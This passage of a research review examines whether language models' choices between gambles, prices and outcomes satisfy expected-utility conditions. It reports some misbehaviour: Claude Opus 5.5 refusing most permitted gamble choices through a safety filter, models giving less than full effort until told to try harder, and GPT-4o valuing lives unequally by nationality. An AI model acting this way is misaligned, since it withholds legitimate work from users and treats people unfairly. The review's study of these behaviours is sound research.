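Tak and colleagues also tested whether emotions make a model's choices less consistent. In one method, *in-context priming*, the prompt tells the model to act as if it felt anger, joy, sadness or fear, with an adverb to set the intensity. The other method, *representation-level steering*, adds a vector for the emotion to the model's activations. The researchers found this vector by comparing activations for emotional and neutral texts.

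Both methods slightly lowered Qwen3's compliance with the four conditions, and stronger steering lowered it more. Tak and colleagues infer that emotion partly disrupts the model's consistency, rather than just giving it different but equally consistent preferences.

Other explanations are possible. In the tests of solvability and independence, a primed model has to maximize money and act frightened at the same time, and it may resolve this conflict differently from one question to the next. In the gambling task, which had no instruction to maximize money, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when the prompt told it to be afraid. A sufficiently risk-averse expected-utility agent would refuse the same gambles, so these choices were extreme but not inconsistent.

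The vectors can also impair a model's understanding of the question. When Qwen3-8B chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow with a strong fear vector applied, it repeatedly wrote that the question was unclear and sometimes read it as asking which option was worse. A model in this state may fail an independence test without having any stable preference that violates independence.

### Reasoning and conversational models

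Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar divide among 20 models, including several large commercial ones. They also put the same questions to 360 people in the United States. The questions came from only three pairs of gambles, but the researchers varied how they presented each pair:

- They reversed the order of the options.
- They turned gains into losses.
- They either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs.
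- They asked for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence explanation, or a choice with a short mathematical one.

Each model answered every version ten times at a temperature of 1. Ge and colleagues then calculated the correlation, across all versions, between each model's choices and those of a risk-neutral agent, which always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff.

The models fell into two groups. The large reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the risk-neutral agent. The large conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5. The order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

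Neither group closely resembled people. Among the large commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human answers, at 0.42. The human answers correlated only 0.14 with those of the risk-neutral agent, but Ge and colleagues had chosen gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoffs, so this figure is weak evidence about people in general.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves like a conversational model, while a version of it with extra training in mathematics behaves like a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues found similar differences between versions of two other open models, Qwen3-30B and Olmo3-7B, and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is probably a key factor separating the two groups. Models usually came closer to the risk-neutral agent when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for a mathematical one.

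Ge and colleagues didn't test independence, because they never added a common component to both options. The order effects are still evidence against expected utility. The scores for gains and losses are harder to interpret, because a model counts as consistent if its choice reverses when the gains become losses. A risk-averse expected-utility agent might take a sure $50 over a 60% chance of $100, and also accept a sure loss of $50 to avoid a 60% chance of losing $100. It chooses the sure option both times, so it gets the lowest possible score on this measure without violating any of the theorem's conditions.

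A model may also have good reason to choose differently when it sees past payoffs instead of probabilities. In an example from the study, the stated chance of $100 is 70%, but the history contains 15 payments of $100 in 20 draws. A model that estimated the chance from the history alone would get 75% and value the gamble at $75 instead of $70. All the models behaved less like the risk-neutral agent when they saw histories, but the reasoning models changed much less than the conversational ones.

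### Newer models and expected payoffs

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They looked for each gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the model values as much as the gamble. In the basic task, the gamble pays 20 tokens with probability 50% and otherwise nothing. The model chose between this gamble and a sure payment, 50 times for each whole number of tokens from 5 to 15. A risk-neutral model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

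The researchers gave this task to 15 OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Results for smaller models changed less steadily, but by GPT-5.6 they too were within half a token of risk neutrality. Newer models' answers also generally varied less when the researchers repeated a question, changed the order of the options or asked for the answer in another format.

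For four leading models, the researchers also rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its meaning, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%", and in 31 ways that added irrelevant information. These changes made almost no difference to the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 was much less stable. Its certainty equivalent changed by 0.95 tokens when the order of the options changed, and by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all eleven choices together or in separate conversations. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the scores measure variation, so its higher numbers mean the opposite.)

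Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they calculate expected payoffs and act on the result. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt asked for reasoning or showed all the choices at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

But older models could usually do the arithmetic too. Two other language models reviewed 13,538 replies in which older and newer models chose the option with the lower expected payoff. Most of the tested models stated an expected payoff in at least 93% of these replies, and the stated figure was rarely wrong. Older models more often went against the expected payoff because of details in the scenario. Among replies from OpenAI models that maximized the expected payoff, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

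These results don't show that the newer models satisfy independence, because every gamble in the study had even odds. An agent could weight a 50% chance correctly but give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. It would look risk neutral in this study but could still violate independence in a common-ratio pair.

### Higher stakes and different recipients

Even GPT-5.6 Sol didn't always maximize expected payoff. Mikaelson and colleagues gave several models gambles with expected payoffs from $10 to $10 million, each paying either half or one and a half times its expected payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected payoff for certainty. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at the highest, and Claude Sonnet 5's figure rose from 10% to 24%. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4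 Maverick stayed close to risk neutral at all stakes.

Mikaelson and colleagues call the first four models inconsistent across stakes. Such inconsistency is a practical problem for anyone who tests a model with small sums and then trusts it with large ones, but it doesn't violate expected-utility theory. An agent with logarithmic utility would give up about 13% at every stake, because √(0.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.87. A utility function that is less curved than the logarithm for small sums and more curved for large ones would make the percentage rise with the stake.

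Some models also became more cautious when they chose for someone else. The table gives certainty equivalents for the gamble on 20 tokens.

| Model | Choosing for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

These differences don't violate the conditions either. "A person gets 20 tokens" and "the model gets 20 tokens" are different outcomes, so a model can assign them different utilities. Since people tend to be risk averse, a model that chooses cautiously for a person may be doing what the person wants.

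### Scenarios with consequences

Mikaelson and colleagues also put gambles into thirteen realistic scenarios, such as choosing a fund for teachers' pensions. Most of the newer models treated these much like plain gambles, but Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the scenarios.

In one test, the model could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14 and explained that it did not value making independent decisions for its own sake. This explanation may not reflect how it reached the choice. But if the explanation is accurate, the test used the wrong ranking of outcomes, because a model that doesn't prefer more autonomy has no reason to maximize the expected number of unreviewed decisions.

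In other scenarios, a result below a fixed threshold would close a bridge or lead the authorities to seize a bank. Models often refused the gamble in these cases, and changing the wording moved their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in scenarios where a low result had no stated consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model's choices are stable when the scenario lets it settle on one rule, whether or not that rule is to maximize the expected payoff.

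A model that treats such a threshold as absolute may violate solvability, like an agent that ranks lotteries first by their risk of catastrophe. But the gambles had a 50% chance of the bad outcome, and many expected-utility agents would refuse them too. A better test would lower this chance to 1%, then to one in a million, and record whether the model ever accepts.

Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. In the token task, it refused every request to choose for itself and 69% of requests to choose for a human. In the scenario about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Tak and colleagues' scoring would presumably count a refusal as a violation of completeness. But the refusals don't show that Opus 5.5 can't rank the options, because they came from a safety filter that gave no reason, and the order of the options made such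 a large difference.

### Prices and menus

Models are less consistent when they have to name a price. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on an online forum, describes a test for *preference reversals*, which psychologists first found in people in the 1970s. In a preference reversal, someone chooses a bet with a high chance of a small prize over a bet with a lower chance of a larger prize, but puts a higher price on the second.

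Suppose a model prefers the safer of two bets but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $5. If these prices are certainty equivalents, the model prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, values the riskier one the same as $5, prefers $5 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safer bet. This cycle violates transitivity. Otherwise, the model's prices don't express the same preferences as its choices.

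Across four models, choices and prices disagreed in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest, a much smaller improvement than one would expect from the studies of simple choices. Random errors could explain some of the disagreements. But the models, like people, tended to put the higher price on the riskier bet, and random errors alone need not favour one direction.

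Tak and colleagues found another inconsistency when they asked models to price mugs, notebooks and other small objects. People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, but all the models did the opposite. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89. Someone could repeatedly buy a typical object from it and sell it back, making $2.72 each time.

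Nobody tried to carry out these trades, and the model might change its prices if it had a record of the previous round. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them offer fair prices instead of prices that favor themselves. When they told the model that it had received the object as a gift and that someone wanted to buy it, the average selling price was $4.13, still well below the buying price.

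Choices from menus are also less consistent than choices from pairs. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tested four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on film recommendations. The models violated transitivity in 5% to 13% of cases and independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30% to 59%. These violations show that a model can rank pairs fairly consistently and still choose differently when the list gets longer, but they don't count against independence over lotteries.

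### Why the results differ

These studies seem to conflict partly because they tested models of different ages and sizes. Tak and colleagues found that switching off thinking made small models much less consistent. Mikaelson and colleagues tested OpenAI's models without a separate thinking phase, and the most recent ones were still almost perfectly risk neutral. Large recent models may be able to compare simple gambles without writing out the calculation, or may write a brief calculation in the reply. The division between reasoning and conversational models that Ge and colleagues observed may therefore matter less for newer models.

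Good results on money gambles are weak evidence that a model would satisfy the independence condition for outcomes other than money. A model can choose between money gambles by calculating their expected payoffs, but no such formula gives the value of a mug or of making a decision independently.

The studies also measure different things. Ge and colleagues reward risk neutrality, which the conditions don't require, while Tak and colleagues mostly reward consistency. For example, Opus 5's caution with large sums is compatible with expected utility, but its sensitivity to the order of the options is not.

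### No test of reduction

No one appears to have published a test of whether language models satisfy reduction. Tak and colleagues define a lottery as a list of outcomes with their final probabilities, so their four conditions assume reduction. Their sample mixtures also state the final probabilities, so the model does not have to multiply any.

Tak and colleagues gave models a choice between a half-and-half urn and one with unknown contents, and most of them nearly always chose the half-and-half urn. Almost all of Halevy's subjects who reduced compound lotteries were neutral about ambiguity, so if the same link holds for language models, these models may dislike compound lotteries. That possibility is a reason to test reduction directly, even though a model that calculates expected payoffs correctly would presumably also multiply the probabilities of a staged lottery correctly, and so satisfy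 reduction.

The choice of urn alone doesn't establish much, because the bet in the sample prompt pays only if the ball is red. A model that expected fewer red balls than black ones in the unknown urn would have good reason to avoid it. Offering bets on both colours would rule out this explanation. Adding Halevy's other two urns, whose contents depend on a first random draw, would test reduction directly.

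## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

A researcher can also test the conditions together. If an agent satisfies all of them, its utility for a lottery is the average of its utilities for the prizes, weighted by probability. The researcher asks a language model to choose between many pairs of options, some of them lotteries, and finds the utilities that best fit its choices. The researcher then checks whether each lottery's utility matches the weighted average for its prizes.

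### Fitting the utilities

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer with a single letter. In most experiments, each model answered each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and saw each pair in both orders. The models, none newer than 2024, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

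Mazeika and colleagues fitted a *Thurstonian* model to the answers. This is a random utility model in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the language model chooses x over y with probability

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0.3 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(0.7), or about 76%. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted shares are as close as possible to the observed ones.

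With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so asking about every pair would be impractical. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the utilities each time.

The order of the options mattered most when a model had no firm preference. GPT-4o then tended to pick whichever outcome was labeled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever was labeled B. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50% share for each outcome, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting answers not used in the fit. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking one letter is how a model expresses indifference. But a strong enough letter bias would also hide a weak preference, because the model would pick the same letter in both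 orders and each outcome would still get a 50% share.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately, and for the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle.

### Lotteries and the average of their prizes

Mazeika and colleagues tested the expected-utility property by treating each lottery as another option. They estimated its utility from the model's choices between it and other options, then compared it with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Suppose $100 has a fitted utility of 0.8 and $0 has −0.6. A lottery with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0 should then have a utility of 0.1. If the utility fitted to the model's choices is −0.1, the gap is 0.2.

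Some of the lotteries stated their probabilities. Others, which the study calls *implicit lotteries*, were uncertain events whose probabilities the model had to estimate. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is.

For both kinds, the average gap was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For implicit lotteries, the correlation between MMLU score and gap was −0.68, so MMLU score accounts for a little under half of the variation in gap size across models. Mazeika and colleagues show each model's gap only in charts.

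A related experiment used 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final results. For example, one starting situation might lead to the good result with 70% probability and the other with 20%. A model that values the starting situations only for what they lead to should value each one at the average of its values for the two results, weighted by their probabilities. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers assumed unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the models' rankings seem to reflect which results usually follow from each situation.

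### Which conditions this checks

If the gap were zero for every possible lottery, the model's ranking of one-stage lotteries would have an expected-utility representation and would therefore satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and solvability. A small average gap on a limited set of lotteries does not establish that the ranking satisfies all these conditions.

A model can violate independence even when the average gap between its utilities for lotteries and their expected utilities is small. Suppose its utilities are 0 for no money, 0.9 for $40 and 1 for $60. A 25% chance of $40 then has an expected utility of 0.225, and a 20% chance of $60 has an expected utility of 0.2. If the model undervalues the first lottery by 0.02 and overvalues the second by 0.02, it chooses the second and makes the common-ratio reversal, although a gap of 0.02 would look like an excellent fit on a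 chart. Mazeika and colleagues did not compare pairs with and without a common component, which would have revealed such reversals.

They also did not search for the probability at which a gamble matches a sure outcome, so solvability is untested. Reduction is untested too, because none of their stated lotteries had other lotteries as prizes. Implicit lotteries may involve several stages (a candidate has to win the nomination before winning the election), but the model isn't given the stages or their probabilities.

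Noise could also explain the trend with capability. Weaker models give noisier answers, and noise alone makes a lottery's fitted utility differ from the average utility of its prizes. The gap could therefore shrink as models improve even if their treatment of risk did not change.

Evidence from implicit lotteries is weaker still, because the average depends on unstated probabilities. If one possible winner has a utility of 0.4 and another has 1.2, any number in between is their average under some pair of probabilities. A model might also rate "a Democrat wins" close to the individual Democrats because it likes or dislikes the party, without averaging anything.

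### Order and distance

Researchers usually judge a fitted utility function by how well it predicts choices left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) repeated the procedure on four sets of outcomes with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome set.

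This is good evidence that the models rank outcomes fairly consistently, but it doesn't measure how far apart the outcomes are in utility, because each prediction depends only on which of two utilities is higher. Ordinal utilities would predict these choices just as well, and averaging ordinal utilities doesn't determine which of two gambles is better.

Even the order of outcomes may be coarse. Suppose a model sorts outcomes into ten groups of equal size, always prefers the higher group, and chooses at random within a group. About nine in ten random pairs come from different groups, and a guess would be right for about half of the rest, so the groups alone would predict about 95% of the model's choices.

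The Thurstonian fit infers the distance between two outcomes from how inconsistently the model chooses between them. The more often the model switches, the closer together the fit places them. The expected-utility theorem derives distances from choices between lotteries, as in the standard gamble, and the two sets of distances need not agree. For example, a model might often switch between a parrot and a parakeet because they are hard to compare, even though its choices between lotteries imply a large difference in utility.

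Suppose an agent never switches its choice between the same two options, satisfies all the conditions, and has utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 for A, B and C. It ranks A first, then B, then a lottery with an even chance of A or C, then C. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit its choices perfectly. But they give the lottery 1, while the average for A and C is 1.5, so the agent seems to violate the expected-utility property. Giving the lottery 1.5 would fit the choices equally well and leave no gap, so the size of the gap here depends on which numbers the researcher chose.

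Conclusions that rely only on the order of the utilities are safer than those that also rely on the distances between them. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such an exchange rate depends on which numbers of lives the model ranks as equally good, and these ties stay the same if the distances change but the order doesn't. The exact rate is less certain because the researchers calculated it from smooth curves fitted through the utilities.

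### More than one ordering

A single ordering may not be enough to describe some models' preferences either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They compared every pair in both orders and under four prompt wordings.

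The researchers tested *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it chooses A over C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. All seven models violated this condition in nearly every task, and did so more than random sampling could explain. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. In Qwen 3.6 35B's answers about cities, however, the excess over random sampling was close to zero.

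Chawla and colleagues take this to rule out any single ordering with random noise, including the kind that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. That inference requires the noise to be the same for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues allow each outcome its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15, 0.5 and 0.5. The model chooses x over y 60% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z only 69% of the time. These choices violate the condition even though they come from a single ordering.

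However, unequal variances cannot produce a cycle of majorities, because the outcome with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, produced such a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Unless this cycle is an accident of sampling, it counts against the Thurstonian model too.

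Chawla and colleagues suggest instead that a model holds several orderings, each consistent in itself, and draws one for each answer. If it uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, though no single answer comes from a cyclic ranking.

They fitted models with up to five orderings and compared them with a single ordering on pairs left out of the fit. In most cases, several orderings predicted these choices at least as well as one did, with the largest gains in the moral and half-life tasks. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the moral dilemmas required the equivalent of almost five orderings, while Gemma 4 31B's required only one. Human answers to the same dilemmas required between two and three.

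Extra orderings need not represent different values. In two of its orderings of American cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population. In its main ordering, Denver was 41st out of 50. (It is actually the 19th largest American city.)

Extra orderings don't explain every inconsistency either. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit had only one ordering. One of these was Gemma 3 12B on half-lives, where violations of the transitivity condition were still well above what sampling would produce. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings, and that nobody has yet confirmed the orderings by another method, such as examining the models' internal activations.

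Their tasks contained no lotteries. If a language model drew a complete utility function for each answer and maximized expected utility with it, its choices would fit the random expected utility model, and each answer would satisfy independence. But a single function averaged from those draws would misdescribe the language model, just as no single ranking describes an electorate whose votes form a cycle.

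### Payments and prices

Asking for amounts of money is a more direct way to measure distances. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. They also named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

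The answers constrain each other. Suppose the person would pay at most $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and at most $500 for flight Y, which costs $350. Buying X would then gain the person $100, and buying Y would gain them $150, so the price of Y could rise by $50 before the person became indifferent. If the model answers $90 to the second question, no dollar values for the two flights fit all its answers.

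Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times. For each description, Ford and colleagues found the dollar values that best fit all the average answers. Five of the models failed the test for all nine descriptions, and Qwen failed it for four. The table shows how far these values were from the average answers, as a percentage of the listed prices, and how often answers to the two kinds of question disagreed.

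| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Comparisons that clearly disagreed | Comparisons that favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
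| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The last two columns differ greatly because the amounts usually disagreed, but rarely by enough to reverse which offer was better. A researcher who checked only the order would have missed most of the disagreements. Qwen's low rate of clear disagreement probably doesn't mean it was consistent, since its errors on hotels were the largest. Its answers may have varied so much that fewer differences could be distinguished from noise.

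The test assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the person however much he has already spent. This might not hold for someone on a tight budget, who could give "inconsistent" answers for good reasons. That could explain an error of a few dollars on a flight more easily than an average error of over $100 on hotel rooms. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they were estimating. The questions were also about what a described person would pay, not what the model itself prefers.

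The prices that models put on gambles can also contradict their choices between them. The preference-reversal experiment described in the previous section used 25,920 separate calls to four models. At the lowest reasoning settings, the models chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in 9.5%. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%.

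Some of this disagreement would remain no matter how the separate answers were paired. If a model chooses the safer bet 90% of the time but gives it the higher price only 40% of the time, at least 50% of its choices must conflict with its prices. This minimum was 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. Noise could still contribute to it, because very noisy prices would favour each bet about half the time even if the model had a clear preference. But a utility function fitted to the choices would often rank the bets differently from one fitted to the prices.

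### Utilities from token scores

Some researchers avoid asking a model the same question repeatedly by looking at the scores behind its answer. Before it produces a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion has the same form as the logit version of a random utility model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* therefore treats the score of each answer label as the utility of the option it stands for.

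At a temperature of 1, the difference between two token scores is the logarithm of the odds. A model that chooses A 99% of the time has a difference of about 4.6, and one that chooses A 99.99% of the time has a difference of about 9.2. Ten sampled answers would probably be identical in both cases, so token scores can distinguish between strong preferences that look the same in a small sample. Developers of closed models usually don't reveal the scores, so the study estimated the same quantities for those models from repeated answers.

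The formula alone doesn't turn scores into utilities. After a question about the capital of France, "Paris" has a higher score than "Rome", but this doesn't show that the model wants the capital to be Paris. The study has to assume that the difference in scores is always the same multiple of the difference in utility, whatever else the prompt contains.

Its own tests count against that assumption. Moving an option to another position, or adding a third investment worse than both of the original two, could change the options' relative scores. The ranking of the options mostly stayed the same after these changes, but the strength of preference did not.

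The study estimated attitudes to risk by asking twelve models to choose between investments, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. It assumes that an investment's utility is

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return, R is the expected value of the squared return, and β measures risk aversion. For example, one investment might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% and 20%. Writing the returns as decimals, R is 0.0125 for the first and 0.0544 for the second. A model is indifferent when β is 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67, and prefers the first investment when β is higher. All twelve models were risk averse, though to different degrees, and the researchers could train an open model to have almost any β they chose.

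These estimates cannot show that a model satisfies independence, because the formula for V already assumes expected utility. The study's test of continuity moves from one investment to another by changing the stated return and standard deviation in steps, rather than by mixing lotteries. Halfway between the two investments above, for example, is one with a return of 8.5% and a standard deviation of 15%. A coin toss between the original two has the same expected return but a standard deviation of 16.2%, because the investment it selects is also uncertain. The formula predicts how a model should value that coin toss, so a researcher could test expected utility by adding such mixtures to the menu.

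### Incentives

Fitted utilities predict some choices in other formats. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would also work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. Their seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. Two versions of the prompt used outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of the model's ranking, respectively. Three other language models then judged which text was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

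Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Texts written with an added instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better ones. Promised consequences could also affect the results, since texts written when winning would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause.

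The missing effect doesn't by itself contradict expected utility. An agent that has no aversion to effort should do its best for any outcome it prefers to nothing, however low it ranks that outcome. But such an agent would not hold back until someone told it to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman draw the more natural conclusion that a model can rank outcomes consistently without those outcomes motivating its work. Alternatively, the models may not have believed that the sponsor existed, although the harmful causes affected their writing under the same pretence.

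A ranking also doesn't show whether the bottom third of the outcomes were bad or merely less good. Choices between lotteries can't settle this, since they leave the zero of the utility scale arbitrary. Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to find a zero by other means. According to Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they showed models pairs of conversations as if the models had taken part in them, asked which had made the models happier, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers. They then used a separate technique to locate zero and divided the experiences into positive and negative ones.

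Williams objects that such answers could reflect preferences, value judgements or role-play rather than pleasant or unpleasant states. The dispute matters for claims about the welfare of AI systems, but it does not affect whether a model satisfies independence or solvability, since neither condition refers to a zero. A simpler zero would be enough for the experiment on incentives. A researcher could include "the sponsor funds nothing" among the outcomes that the model ranks, and then promise the model some outcomes that rank above this one and some that rank below it.

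## Whether AI agents should satisfy the conditions

Developers have two practical reasons to want an AI agent to satisfy the conditions. People can exploit an agent that contradicts itself, and developers can use contradictions to find faults even when nobody knows the right answer. Critics reply that some goals should never be traded for others, or that expected-utility theory is the wrong standard for a language model.

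### Profiting from contradictions

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money for one side whatever happens. If an agent buys and sells bets at its own stated probabilities, and those probabilities contradict each other, someone can construct a Dutch book against it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered each question in a separate chat at a low reasoning setting. The last column shows a bettor's guaranteed profit from bets that pay $1.

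| First claim | Second claim | Stated probabilities | Bettor's trades | Sure gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | Someone else wins | 50% and 55% | Sell both | 5 cents |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | It does not | 35% and 88% | Sell both | 23 cents |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | It controls at least 75% | 60% and 80% | Buy the first, sell the second | At least 20 cents |
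| A conflict between India and Pakistan kills at least 1,000 people before 2027 | The death toll reaches four figures | 3% and 10% | Buy the first, sell the second | 7 cents |

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such contradictions. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. For each stock they asked 14 such questions, each in a separate session, and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. The average was about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Naming the company and adding a news headline made GPT-OSS-120B's answers much less coherent. Nobody could trade at these prices, so the profits only measure incoherence.

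Contradictory probabilities are a fault even if nobody bets on them. Lowering both of Gemini's probabilities about Taiwan by 11.5 percentage points, to 23.5% and 76.5%, removes the contradiction and makes the forecast more accurate whatever China does. The sum of the squared errors falls from 1.197 to 1.170 if there is a blockade, and from 0.137 to 0.110 if there isn't. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier proof that an adjustment of this kind exists for every incoherent set of probabilities. The argument doesn't apply to independence, because a preference between two lotteries has no true answer to compare it with.

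There is less evidence about preferences. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observed that language models with intransitive preferences are open to money pumps, and those with incoherent probabilities to Dutch books. Song and colleagues found that Llama 2 and 3 models generally satisfied transitivity, and that violations occurred only in versions with extra training for chat or for following instructions. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that predicts the next word must have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Even if this is true, we still don't know how large the violations are, and a guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar from exploiting them matters much less than one of 20 cents.

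None of this evidence concerns independence or reduction. A rank-dependent agent that squares probabilities could state coherent probabilities and still make the Allais choices. To exploit it, someone would have to offer it a sequence like Ana's, in which it can pay before a draw to restrict its later choice. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on an online forum, points out that the expected-utility theorem does not mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments therefore need their own premises. The argument about Ana assumed reduction, and it also assumed that a risk she had survived no longer mattered.

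### Penalties that need no right answers

Andrews proposes using contradictions both to evaluate models and to train them. Developers would generate artificial problems, collect a model's answers, calculate a penalty and train the model to reduce it. He describes three penalties, for different kinds of answer:

- For stated probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.
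- For purchases of ordinary goods, it measures how much one has to tighten the model's budgets before its purchases stop contradicting each other.
- For purchases of claims on uncertain events, such as rain, it is 1 minus the score from Echenique and Saito's test.

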